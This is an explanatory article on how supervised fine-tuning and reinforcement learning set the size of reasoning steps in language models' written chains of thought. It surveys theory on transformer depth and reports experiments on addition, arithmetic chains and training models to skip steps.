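# How training sets the size of the steps in a language model's written reasoning

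## What a reasoning step is and how much a model can compute between steps

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Before answering a question in mathematics, programming or planning, many current models write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT). A model can work through a problem in small steps or large ones, and training strongly influences which it writes.

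Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, a study of models trained to leave out steps, use the equation A·B·x·C − D/F = 0 as an illustration. The four-step solution for x is:

1. A·B·x·C = D/F
2. A·B·x = D/F/C
3. B·x = D/F/C/A
4. x = D/F/C/A/B

The two-step solution is:

1. A·B·x·C = D/F
2. x = D/F/C/A/B

Both solutions reach the same answer. The four-step version makes one rearrangement per line, but the last line of the two-step version makes three. It divides by C, then A, then B, without showing the results of the first two divisions. A model that writes the shorter version has to do those divisions inside the network.

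The model has little hidden work to do when the equation uses letters, because it can write the last line one symbol at a time, taking each factor from the line above. It has more to do when the equation uses numbers. Suppose A, B and C are 2, 3 and 5, and D/F is 240. The longer solution goes through 2·3·x = 48 and 3·x = 24 to reach x = 8, while the shorter one goes straight from 2·3·x·5 = 240 to x = 8. Since 8 is a single symbol, the model must finish the whole calculation before writing it.

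A reasoning step is one written intermediate result, such as one line in solving an equation. Step size is the amount of computation the model must do between one written step and the next, so coarse steps require more computation than fine ones.

### Why the number of layers matters

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. To choose the next token, the network turns every token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. The network uses the top layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. It yields one token, which the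 model adds to the end of the text before the next pass begins. This design is called the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes it as the core of essentially all large language models in use.

A layer performs many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. When each operation in a chain needs the result of the one before, the chain must therefore pass through the layers in order. The number of layers limits how long the chain can be, and that number stays the same however long the question is.

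Regrouping operations can shorten some chains. In the numerical example, the network could divide 240 by 5 and multiply 2 by 3 at the same time, then divide 48 by 6. This takes two rounds instead of the three in the written solution, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine how many operations a model can chain together. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports experiments in which small transformers with two to six layers learned to follow chains of hops through a text of 100 symbols. Each added layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could learn. Other problems have no known regrouping of this kind.

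A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once it has written 2·3·x = 48, the tokens of that line enter the next pass at the bottom layer and go through the whole stack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Later passes can also use vectors that earlier passes computed, but that information can only stay at the same layer or move to a higher one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that only written tokens carry information from the top layer back to the bottom.

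Li and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. One task gave the network a sequence of reorderings of five objects and asked for their combined effect. Networks that wrote out the partial results solved it. Without this written trace, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. The trace might have helped only because it gave the network more correct answers to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same partial results at positions within the question, where the network never read them back. On the three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, networks that wrote a trace did much better than these, especially when they had few layers. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow networks did well at moderate lengths without reading anything back.

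Extra tokens alone do not seem to be enough to improve a model's answers. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022) in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the written reasoning it would have needed, and did no better than when it answered immediately. The model had more forward passes, but it could not use the dots to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

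Theorists have proved general versions of this argument, in which a "step" is a single generated token and n is the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that taking a number of steps proportional to log n adds little to a transformer's power. Taking a number proportional to n lets it simulate any finite-state machine (a device that updates one of a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol), and polynomially many steps let it solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues proved that T steps are enough to compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, added that for any reasonable limit r(n) of at least n steps, raising the limit to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, makes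 strictly more problems solvable. Some of the difference between having a trace and having none depends on unproved conjectures about circuits. All of these results also describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't quantify how much a given model can do between two lines of algebra.

### Three meanings of "can compute"

The claim that a model can do a computation in one pass has three easily confused meanings. It may mean that some setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would do the computation. It may mean that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights little by little to reduce error on training examples, would find such a setting. Or it may mean that a particular trained model does the computation reliably. Single-pass capacity refers only to the third meaning, the work that a given trained model can do reliably without writing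 intermediate results.

With the right weights, a transformer can often compute a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that a transformer with 32 layers can simulate a finite-state machine on strings of up to 107 symbols, and can decide whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. So a task that a fixed number of layers cannot do on arbitrarily long inputs may still be possible at every size that matters in practice. But these figures come from weights constructed in a proof, not from measurements of a trained model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) point out that a proof that no weights can do a task also rules out learning it, whereas a proof that some weights can do it does not show that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe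 connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a model learns to compute without written steps can fall far short of what it could compute. The researchers trained small models on invented facts about 500 people ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on questions that chain the facts together, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and the test questions used combinations of facts absent from training. With about 20,000 training questions, accuracy was 99.9% on chains of two facts, 2.5% on chains of three and 2.0% on chains of four.

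| Chain length | Base amount of training questions | 10 times | 50 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts | 2.5% | 94.6% | – | – |
| Four facts | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 100% |

The architecture was the same throughout, so weights that answer four-fact questions always existed, but gradient descent failed to find them with 50 times the base data and found them with 100 times. Yao and colleagues traced most of this need for data to the number of possible combinations of relations, which multiplies with every added fact. Training on short chains first reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with every added fact.

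Yao and colleagues found the intermediate people, in order, in successively higher layers of the model that had learned chains of four. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the length of the chain, so each added layer did not double the length the model could handle. A likely reason is that the model stored these facts in its weights and could not begin a look-up until it had the name from the previous one. How much work fits into one pass therefore depends on the kind of task as well as on the network.

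Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%. That threshold was reasonable for their purpose but would be too low for a step inside a reasoning trace. If ten steps must all be right, each is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole trace is right about 11% of the time. By the same arithmetic, replacing two fine steps that are each 99% reliable with one coarse step improves accuracy only if the coarse step is more than 98% reliable.

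Single-pass capacity can also change even when the architecture doesn't, as the four-fact questions show. A model that starts to write coarser steps may have become able to do more in one pass, or it may be writing steps that are too hard for it to compute in one pass. Telling which requires measuring what trained models do without a trace. A later section covers these measurements and the upper bounds on the serial work an architecture allows.

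### How training can change step size

Two kinds of training matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with worked solutions and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each token of the solution. If the question and its solution together form the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and the solution takes up the last m of them, the quantity to minimise is the average of

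−ln p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

over those m tokens. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the next token when all the preceding ones are in front of it. The model learns to imitate, and step size is part of what it imitates. Four-line solutions teach it to write the second line after the first. Two-line solutions teach it to write x = D/F/C/A/B at that point. Nothing in the formula registers whether the network can do the intermediate divisions internally. If it cannot, training still pushes it toward lines that look like the examples.

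In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model samples several complete outputs (rollouts) for a problem, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer. A program rewards each rollout by comparing its final answer with the known solution, and training makes the tokens of highly rewarded rollouts more probable and those of the others less probable. The model is given no example trace to imitate, so step size changes only through its effect on the reward. Coarse steps become more common if rollouts that contain them score better, for instance because the developer penalizes length. Checking the answer gives some protection against steps that are too hard, since rollouts that fail because of them receive less reward. That protection weakens when the length penalty is large enough that the reward gained from shorter outputs offsets the reward lost to some wrong answers.

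Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of training gives the trace a purpose besides resembling human text, which is to help solve hard problems. They think it has so far shaped traces less than pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) has, though this could change if developers scale it up.

### Trace length and step size are different quantities

The length of a trace is an unreliable measure of step size because traces also contain material that adds no new result. The two-line solution is both shorter and coarser than the four-line one, but a model may also lengthen a trace by restating the question, copying a line it has already written or repeating a finished calculation. The table below adds repetition to the two solutions of the equation.

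| Trace | Written lines | Most rearrangements in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step solution, every line written twice | 8 | 1 |
| Four-step solution | 4 | 1 |
| Two-step solution, every line written twice | 4 | 3 |
| Two-step solution | 2 | 3 |

Dropping the copies cuts the trace from eight lines to four without changing the step size. Dropping intermediate results, which cuts it from four lines to two, also triples the work in the largest step. The two four-line traces are equally long but differ in step size by a factor of three. A fall in the average number of tokens could therefore come from either change or both, and telling them apart requires checking which intermediate results are still in the text. In real traces, repetition is harder to separate from work, because repeating a calculation sometimes catches an error.

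## How the step size in training examples affects accuracy

A developer who fine-tunes a model on worked solutions has to decide how much reasoning to put in each step. Smaller steps make a mistake in any one step less likely, but the solution then has more steps where a mistake can occur.

Suppose a task takes 12 operations and the model must get every step right. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its probability of solving the task is the probability of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. The step probabilities below are invented.

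| Operations per step | Number of steps | Probability that one step is right | Probability that the whole task is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.985 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Two operations per step works best here. A two-operation step fails 1.5% of the time, whereas two one-operation steps together fail about 2% of the time. A three-operation step fails 3% of the time, and the added difficulty outweighs the benefit of fewer steps.

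Merging operations into one step can only improve accuracy if writing a step can itself introduce errors. The model has to find its place in the problem, copy numbers from earlier lines and set up the next calculation, and it can make a mistake in any of these. If all errors came from the operations, and operations were equally reliable in coarse and fine steps, step size would not affect accuracy.

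Doubling the task to 24 operations would square every number in the last column and leave their order unchanged, so two operations per step would still be best. The best step size would be larger for longer tasks only if something else also changed with the length of the task.

### A formula for the best number of steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, put this trade-off into a formula for addition problems. A problem has T additions, and a trace solves it in N steps of about T/N additions each. In each step the model first writes a sub-problem, such as "2 + 1 =", and then its answer. The accuracy of the whole trace is

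A(N) = α[(1 − σ(T)) (1 − E(N, M, T))]^N

Here σ(T) is the probability of writing the wrong sub-problem. It rises with T because the right part is harder to pick out of a longer expression. E is the probability of answering the sub-problem wrongly. It falls as the steps get finer and as M rises. M, the largest number of additions the model can do in one step, represents its single-pass capacity. The constant α does not depend on N.

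In the simplest version both error rates are linear: σ = T/C, where C is a constant, and E = T/(NM). Accuracy then rises with the number of steps up to a maximum and falls after it. Write x for the fraction of M that each step uses, so that x = T/(NM). Setting the derivative of ln A(N) to zero gives

ln(1 − x) + x/(1 − x) = −ln(1 − σ)

The best x depends only on σ, so a model with twice the M does best with half as many steps, each twice as large. A longer task raises σ, which makes each extra step riskier and favours larger steps. For M = 10, the best step has about 1.3 additions when σ is 1%, 2.6 when it is 5% and 4.5 when it is 20%. The best number of steps also rises with task length, because T grows faster than the best step size. Making the task five times longer, which takes σ from 1% to 5%, roughly doubles the best step size and multiplies the best number of steps by about two and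 a half.

Wu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear error rates, assuming mainly that E falls at a slowing rate as N grows. They prove that accuracy then goes to zero as the number of steps grows without limit, and they derive a lower bound on the best number of steps. The bound moves in the expected directions as T and M change, but it is loose. When σ is small, it rules out only steps that fail more than about 86% of the time. The best number of steps need not move with the bound, so outside the linear case, the evidence that it changes with T and M comes from experiments.

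Other theories derive a best length in different ways. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* treats an answer as a choice among many options and the trace as a tree that narrows them down. Reasoning in steps does harm if the tree has too few branches at each point, but above a critical number of branches there is a best depth. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors in long traces to limited attention capacity rather than to the difficulty of the sub-tasks.

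### Experiments with addition problems

Wu and colleagues tested their account on versions of GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, with five to nine layers. The training problems had 12 to 80 additions, and each step in the solutions handled 1 to 12 of them. All numbers were modulo 10, so the answer to any sub-problem was a single digit. The model had to find that digit without writing partial sums. For 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), a solution with one addition per step gives the results 3, 6, 0 and 5, and a solution with two additions per step gives 6 and 5. A special token after the question set the step size, so the researchers could test one trained model at many step sizes. They used 100 questions for each combination of problem length and step size.

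Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. On longer problems, accuracy peaked with more steps and more additions per step. Models with more layers did best with fewer, larger steps, which fits the fact that a model's layers limit how much sequential work it can do.

The training losses support separating σ from E. Between the smallest and largest steps, the loss differed by a factor of about three on the tokens that state a sub-problem and by a factor of about 10,000 on the tokens that answer it. Step size therefore hardly affected the risk in setting up a step but very strongly affected the risk in answering it.

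The researchers then trained some models only on solutions of the best length for the model and problem, and others on an even mixture of step sizes. At test time, each model could use any step size. A six-layer model trained on the best lengths beat a nine-layer model trained on the mixture on problems with 32 additions, and its lead was larger on problems with 64. Part of that gain may come from repetition, since training on one step size gives a model far more examples of it than training on a mixture of twelve.

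The formula leaves out error correction, which changes the trade-off. According to Papernotes' *When More Is Less*, an unofficial summary of the paper's 2026 conference version, Wu and colleagues also trained a six-layer model on solutions that sometimes contained a mistake followed by its correction. The best number of steps fell from 4 to 2 for problems with 16 additions and from 10 to 5 for problems with 40. These figures are second-hand, but a drop makes sense because a model that can correct a bad step can take larger, riskier ones.

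Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They sampled 60 solutions to each problem in a set of hard competition problems, using worked examples of differing complexity to vary the length of the solutions, and counted each line as a step. Accuracy was highest at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and at 4 steps for the model with 72 billion. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiments, because the number of lines is a poor measure of step size and a solution may be long because the model has already made a mistake.

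### The length that reinforcement learning settles on

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to choose a step size. Wu and colleagues took a GPT-2 model trained on an equal mixture of solution lengths, gave it problems with 24 additions and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model came to favour five-step solutions, which were also the most accurate, at 96%.

They explain this by treating each solution length as an option that gives a reward of 1 with probability A(N) and 0 otherwise. If training raises the average reward by making small adjustments to the probability of each option, the model ends up using only the most accurate length, without the reward needing a term for length. The argument assumes that each A(N) stays fixed, but reinforcement learning can also make the model better at steps of a given size.

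The 96% figure also shows that the linear formula is far from realistic. For five steps to succeed together 96% of the time, each must succeed at least 99.2% of the time (if α is no greater than 1). With E = T/(NM), M would have to be about 600, but no step in training had more than 12 additions. The real error rate must stay close to zero for small steps and rise steeply for larger ones, as in the invented table.

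Wu and colleagues found that a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave shorter responses to programming problems during reinforcement learning while its accuracy rose. They measured average response length, not the size of the steps.

Reinforcement learning often has the opposite effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that it usually lengthens traces. Both observations can be true if some models start below their best length and others start above it. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) supports this reading. It found that several reinforcement-learning algorithms brought a given model to a similar final length on a given task, although the lengths changed differently early in training. The final length was greater for harder mathematics problems and smaller for larger models in the same family.

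The errors in long traces also seem to vary from one attempt to the next. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* compared models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at different average lengths. Single answers were most accurate at an intermediate length, but the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept improving with length. Random errors that accumulate over many steps would produce this pattern, since they lead different attempts to different wrong answers.

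### Coarser examples need more data

Wu and colleagues show which step size suits a model after a given amount of training. The success rate of a coarse step also depends on how many examples the model has seen. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, measured this with chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. They wrote the training solutions in three formats. For "start with 5, add 4, multiply by 3", the formats look like this:

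- Explicit: 5 + 4 = 9, then 9 × 3 = 4.
- Composed: (5 + 4) × 3 = 4. The line contains both operations but not the intermediate value 9.
- Implicit: only the multiplication and its result, 4. The addition and the value 9 are both missing.

Researchers fine-tuned eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 768,000 chains of 8, 16 or 24 operations. They then tested the models on chains of 32 to 104 operations. Compressed solutions put two or four operations in each step. At every model size, models trained with more operations per step needed more training to reach the same accuracy.

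This may be because larger steps have many more possible inputs. If each operation is one of three types and combines the running value with another number from 0 to 22, a one-operation step has 3 × 23² = 1,587 possible inputs. A two-operation step has 3² × 23³ = 109,503, and a four-operation step has more than 521 million. A network that learns to chain the operations internally doesn't need to see all of these, but it has to learn the chain from compressed examples, which leave out the intermediate values. Yao and colleagues found a similar growth in the amount of training data needed when their models had to combine more facts without writing out the steps.

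More examples can therefore raise the success rate of a coarse step, which can change the best step size. In the invented table, if enough training raised the success rate of the four-operation step from 0.93 to 0.98, the whole task would succeed 94% of the time and four operations per step would become the best choice.

The examples also need variety. Matsutani and colleagues compared one pass over 384,000 examples with 64 passes over 6,000, which takes the same amount of computation. Both compressed formats benefited more from the varied data than the explicit format did. Repeated passes over the 6,000 examples gave better results than a single pass for the composed format but worse results for the implicit format, probably because the models memorized solutions. A developer who compresses a small set of traces may therefore no longer have enough data, even though *Supervised Fine-Tuning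 for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces depends relatively little on the quantity of data.

#### Splitting a coarse step

Matsutani and colleagues also tested whether a model that has learned coarse steps can break them into smaller ones. They trained models on chains with an even number of operations, always two per step, and tested them on chains with an odd number. Solving an odd chain requires one single-operation step, which the models had never seen. They solved long even chains but scored near chance (1 in 23) on odd ones, because imitation had taught them to treat a pair of operations as one unit.

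The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to odd chains of 9 to 15 operations, rewarding only correct answers. The models learned to solve odd chains of up to 103 operations. Their responses lengthened sharply when the reward began to rise, then shortened. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first wrote out operations one at a time, then went back to pairs and gave the leftover operation its own step. Responses did not lengthen on even chains, where the models had no need to split a pair. Reinforcement learning can thus reverse the effect of a poor step size in the fine-tuning data, provided the model sometimes samples a finer step and that step earns a reward.

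The difficulty of a step depends on more than the number of operations in it. In another experiment, Matsutani and colleagues arranged solutions as a hierarchy, in which the model solved separate chunks and combined their results later. Models trained on these solutions failed on chains longer than those in training, whereas models trained to work steadily forward or backward through the chain did not. The researchers suspect that a hierarchy requires more working memory because the model must keep track of several results from different places in the trace.

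### Comparisons on ordinary reasoning data

The effect of step size is easy to isolate in generated arithmetic problems, because a program can write the same solution at any level of detail. Studies that use ordinary mathematics data usually vary other factors along with step size.

Matsutani and colleagues had Qwen3.5-Flash rewrite the solutions to a set of competition problems in the composed and implicit formats. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each version, and again training on the compressed formats took more data than training on the originals. But Qwen3.5-Flash didn't write the originals, so the rewritten solutions may have differed from them in wording as well as step size.

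Ordinary solutions also have unplanned gaps, as when a textbook leaves out a line that seems obvious to an expert. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these omissions "thought leaps" and presents CoT-Bridge, a model trained to find them and write the missing steps. Models fine-tuned on the repaired solutions performed significantly better, including on kinds of reasoning outside the training domain. The repaired data also helped when one model learned from another's traces and when reinforcement learning followed. These gains would be expected if the original gaps required more than the models could do in one step. But the repair also makes the solutions longer and adds text in CoT-Bridge's style, so the results don't establish that cause.

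The problem is larger when the traces come from different teachers, the models whose outputs serve as training examples. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) covers students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its long traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for extended reasoning, and its short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. A long trace from a reasoning model may contain finer steps, but it may also contain false starts, checks and changes of plan. Any of these might make a small student do badly, so the difficulty named in the title can't be attributed to step size.

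| Comparison | What changes along with step size |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, addition | Length |
| Matsutani and colleagues, arithmetic chains | Length, and in the implicit format which operations the trace states |
| Matsutani and colleagues, competition mathematics | Length, writer and possibly wording |
| *Mind the Gap* | Length and the writer of the added steps |
| *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, long and short traces | Length, style and teacher |

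Finer steps take more lines, so length changes in every row, but that alone is probably not a serious problem. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, argue that a trace helps because of its content, not its length. The survey likewise reports that removing similar or repeated steps from training traces can improve performance and save tokens.

The style of the traces is harder to rule out as a cause. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only on flawed long traces works nearly as well as the usual practice of keeping traces that reach the right answer. Models also improved substantially after training only on problems they could already solve. The paper concludes that students mainly learn a pattern of reasoning from such data, not facts. If so, traces from two teachers could produce different students even if the steps were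 the same size. A cleaner test on ordinary mathematics would keep the problems, teacher and solution method the same and change only the step size, by splitting lines or merging neighbouring ones.

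## Training a model to skip steps

In most of the experiments described so far, people or programs wrote the coarse solutions that the models imitated. Liu and colleagues instead had models shorten their own solutions and trained them on the short versions that reached the right answer. They took the idea from psychologists who had watched people skip steps as they gained practice.

### Step skipping in people

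In *How People Learn to Skip Steps* (1996), Stephen Blessing and John Anderson had participants solve problems in Symbol Fun, an invented task similar to algebra. Unfamiliar symbols stand for the variables and operators, and the solver rewrites a line of symbols until the one that stands for x is alone on the left (Blessing, *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples*, 1996). Because the task is artificial, researchers can control what people know about it at the start.

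Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, give a typical problem with its translation into ordinary letters:

1. −x + A = B
2. −x = B − A
3. x = B + A

The last line follows the rules of Symbol Fun but not those of algebra, which would give x = A − B. Someone who skips a step goes straight from line 1 to line 3.

Blessing and Anderson distinguished two kinds of skipping, using records of what participants said as they worked. In overt skipping, a person stops writing a line but still works through it mentally. In covert skipping, which may come with more practice, the person stops doing the step mentally too. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite the same study as evidence that people stop mentioning worked examples as they learn, which fits the view that they move from copying examples to applying rules. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise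 for Word Problems*, a review of five studies of mathematics teaching, reports skipping after only about 25 minutes of learning.

Someone who leaves out a written line may still do that step mentally. Blessing and Dronek had 26 students solve 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half had to skip the middle line from the start, and the other half only after 48 problems. At four points, the students also judged whether one line followed from another, and half of these pairs had a line missing in between. On those pairs, the students who started skipping late fell further behind the others over time. Blessing and Dronek infer that the late starters had never skipped the step mentally. They suggest that someone already fluent in the separate steps may have little reason to merge them.

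When a language model skips a written step, it may still compute the missing result in its middle layers, or it may have learned to reach the later result without it. Liu and colleagues' experiments measure only written steps and answers, so they cannot show which happened.

### The training procedure

Liu and colleagues start from a set of questions with complete solutions and repeat a cycle:

1. Fine-tune a model on the complete solutions. Each question comes with the instruction "Solve it in n steps", where n is the number of steps in its solution.
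2. Give the model the same questions again, but ask for one or two steps fewer.
3. Keep the solutions that are short enough and reach the right answer.
4. Add these to the complete solutions, train a new model on the mixture, and go back to step 2.

The main experiments repeat the cycle five times. In each round, the researchers also train a "standard" model on the mixture without the instruction, so the number of steps it writes is not fixed in advance. Most of the test results come from this model.

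A shortened solution becomes a training example only if the model reached the right answer with it, which gives some protection that ordinary imitation lacks. But the intermediate steps aren't checked, so a solution with a mistake in the middle can get through if its answer happens to be right. This is unlikely when the answer is a long algebraic expression, but more likely when it is one of four compass directions, because a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

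The experiments used three tasks. Each had test questions like those in training and two sets of longer ones, labelled OOD-easy and OOD-hard (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data).

| Task | Training questions | OOD-easy | OOD-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in unfamiliar symbols | Up to 7 variables and 5 steps | 8 or 9 variables | 10 to 14 variables, at least 9 steps |
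| Addition, one digit at a time | Numbers of up to 3 digits | One number has 4 to 7 digits | Both numbers have 4 to 7 digits |
| Direction faced after a list of turns | Up to 10 turns | 11 to 20 turns | 21 to 30 turns |

The training sets were small, with 2,080 to 5,770 questions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion. They ran each main experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

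#### Cold start and warm start

Liu and colleagues call it a cold start when they begin with a model that has seen only complete solutions and so has never had to skip steps. The cold start worked for the algebra task, where Llama 2 wrote the requested number of steps more than 99% of the time. On the other two tasks, the models almost never shortened their solutions when asked.

For those tasks, the researchers used a warm start, meaning they added some shortened solutions to the first training set. For addition, they merged two single-digit sums into one two-digit sum. For directions, they left out adjacent turns that cancel, such as a right turn followed by a left. Each shortened solution skipped only one step.

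These shortcuts differ in how much the model has to do in a single step. A two-digit sum takes more arithmetic than either of the sums it replaces. To cancel a right turn against a left, the model only has to notice the pair, because together the turns leave the direction unchanged.

### How failed shortcuts became reliable

Llama 2's first attempts to shorten its algebra were nearly all wrong. When Liu and colleagues asked for one step fewer, 8.14% of its answers were correct, and when they asked for two fewer, 2.77% were. They added the roughly 550 usable solutions to the 5,770 complete ones in the training data. Each round of training produced more correct short solutions to use in the next, and eventually over 90% were correct.

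These percentages come from questions that were also in the training data, so memorization may explain some of the rise. The results on new questions of the same difficulty are better evidence that the models learned to skip steps. In the table below, "before" refers to a model trained only on complete solutions, and "after" refers to the standard model from the fifth round.

| Task | Model | Average steps before | Average steps after | Accuracy after |
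|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Llama 2 | 3.19 | 2.43 | 99.80% |
| Algebra | phi-3-mini | 3.19 | 2.75 | 99.90% |
| Addition | Llama 2 | 2.86 | 1.46 | 99.17% |
| Addition | phi-3-mini | 2.86 | 2.08 | 99.93% |
| Directions | Llama 2 | 7.01 | 6.45 | 100% |
| Directions | phi-3-mini | 7.01 | 6.12 | 99.70% |

Accuracy had been at least 99.6% in every case before the training, so skipping steps barely reduced accuracy on problems of familiar length. The reduction in steps ranged from 8% for Llama 2 on directions to 49% for the same model on addition.

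The steps also became larger. At first, Llama 2 added only single digits. In later rounds of training, it put more digits into each sum, and its multi-digit sums became more accurate. In a sum such as 90 + 64 + 1 = 155, the model has to work out the carry before it writes the first digit of the result. The rising accuracy therefore suggests that training increased how much work the model could do in one step, not just how often it tried larger steps.

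Liu and colleagues also ran the algebra task for nine rounds with phi-3-mini, this time asking it for up to four fewer steps. The average number of steps fell on all the test sets and seemed to level off by the ninth round. Accuracy on the OOD-hard set rose to just over 18%.

The researchers interpret the plateau as a stable balance between accuracy and efficiency. The training mixture may also contribute, because it keeps all the complete solutions in every round and so always gives the model long examples to imitate. When the researchers trained phi-3-mini only on the shortened algebra solutions from the fifth round, it averaged 1.94 steps on problems of familiar length, compared with 2.75 for the mixture. It was also less accurate, scoring 93.66% instead of 98.95% on the OOD-easy set and 7.86% instead of 11.13% on the OOD-hard set. The complete solutions thus lengthen the model's reasoning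 but seem to help with unfamiliar problems.

### Skipping a step and losing one

Models also skip steps without being trained to. Liu and colleagues found that models trained only on complete algebra solutions wrote too few steps on problems longer than those in training, and that this hurt their accuracy.

The addition results show the same failure. Every problem in the two OOD sets has a number with at least four digits, so a complete solution needs at least four steps. Llama 2, trained only on complete solutions to problems with numbers of at most three digits, averaged 3.25 steps on the OOD-easy set, where it solved 0.06% of the problems, and 3.69 on the OOD-hard set, where it solved none. The model seems to have kept close to the solution lengths in its training data.

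Liu and colleagues give two solutions to 3909 + 641, one intended as a full solution and one with skipped steps. Adding one column at a time would take four sums, but each of these solutions has three:

| | Failed solution | Successful solution |
|---|---|---|
| First sum | 0 + 1 = 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Second sum | 9 + 4 = 13 | 90 + 64 + 1 = 155 |
| Third sum | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Answer | 1031 | 4550 |

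Every sum in the failed solution is correct, but the model drops the last digit of 3909 and adds 641 to 390. The successful solution combines the tens and hundreds columns into one sum, so every digit still contributes to the answer. Skipping a step here means leaving out a line but still reaching the result that depended on it. Only the successful solution does this, because the failed one also leaves out the calculation in the missing line.

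We can tell these cases apart by their accuracy, but not by counting steps. In the algebra task, the short answers became more accurate over the rounds of training and appeared on different problems. Before training, Llama 2 left out steps mainly as problems grew longer. Afterwards, it also consistently skipped steps on short problems, where it could do so safely.

Fewer lines can also mean fewer chances to make a copying mistake. In another pair of solutions from Liu and colleagues, a model has to divide both sides of an equation by C. The five-line solution leaves one of the four terms on the right undivided, which makes its answer wrong. The four-line solution takes a different route and gets the right answer. This resembles the risk of writing the wrong sub-problem in Wu and colleagues' formula. Two selected examples do not show how often shorter solutions help in this way.

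### Does skipping help with harder problems?

Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing skipped and complete solutions keeps or improves a model's ability to solve problems longer than those in training. Their results for the two OOD sets, before and after five rounds, are:

| Model and task | OOD-easy accuracy | OOD-hard accuracy | OOD-hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 85.91% → 90.67% | 7.94% → 8.10% | 11.57 → 10.92 |
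| Llama 2, addition | 0.06% → 13.97% | 0.00% → 4.75% | 3.69 → 2.06 |
| Llama 2, directions | 90.00% → 89.33% | 42.00% → 51.80% | 19.39 → 19.49 |
| phi-3-mini, algebra | 98.04% → 98.95% | 4.05% → 11.13% | 10.01 → 7.98 |
| phi-3-mini, addition | 35.93% → 46.61% | 5.39% → 14.98% | 5.44 → 2.59 |
| phi-3-mini, directions | 91.47% → 93.73% | 62.67% → 73.87% | 24.85 → 23.77 |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but several of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On OOD-easy addition, phi-3-mini gained about 11 points, but the standard deviations before and after training were both above 12 points. Scores also remained low on the OOD-hard algebra and addition sets, where every model in the table got at least 85% of the problems wrong.

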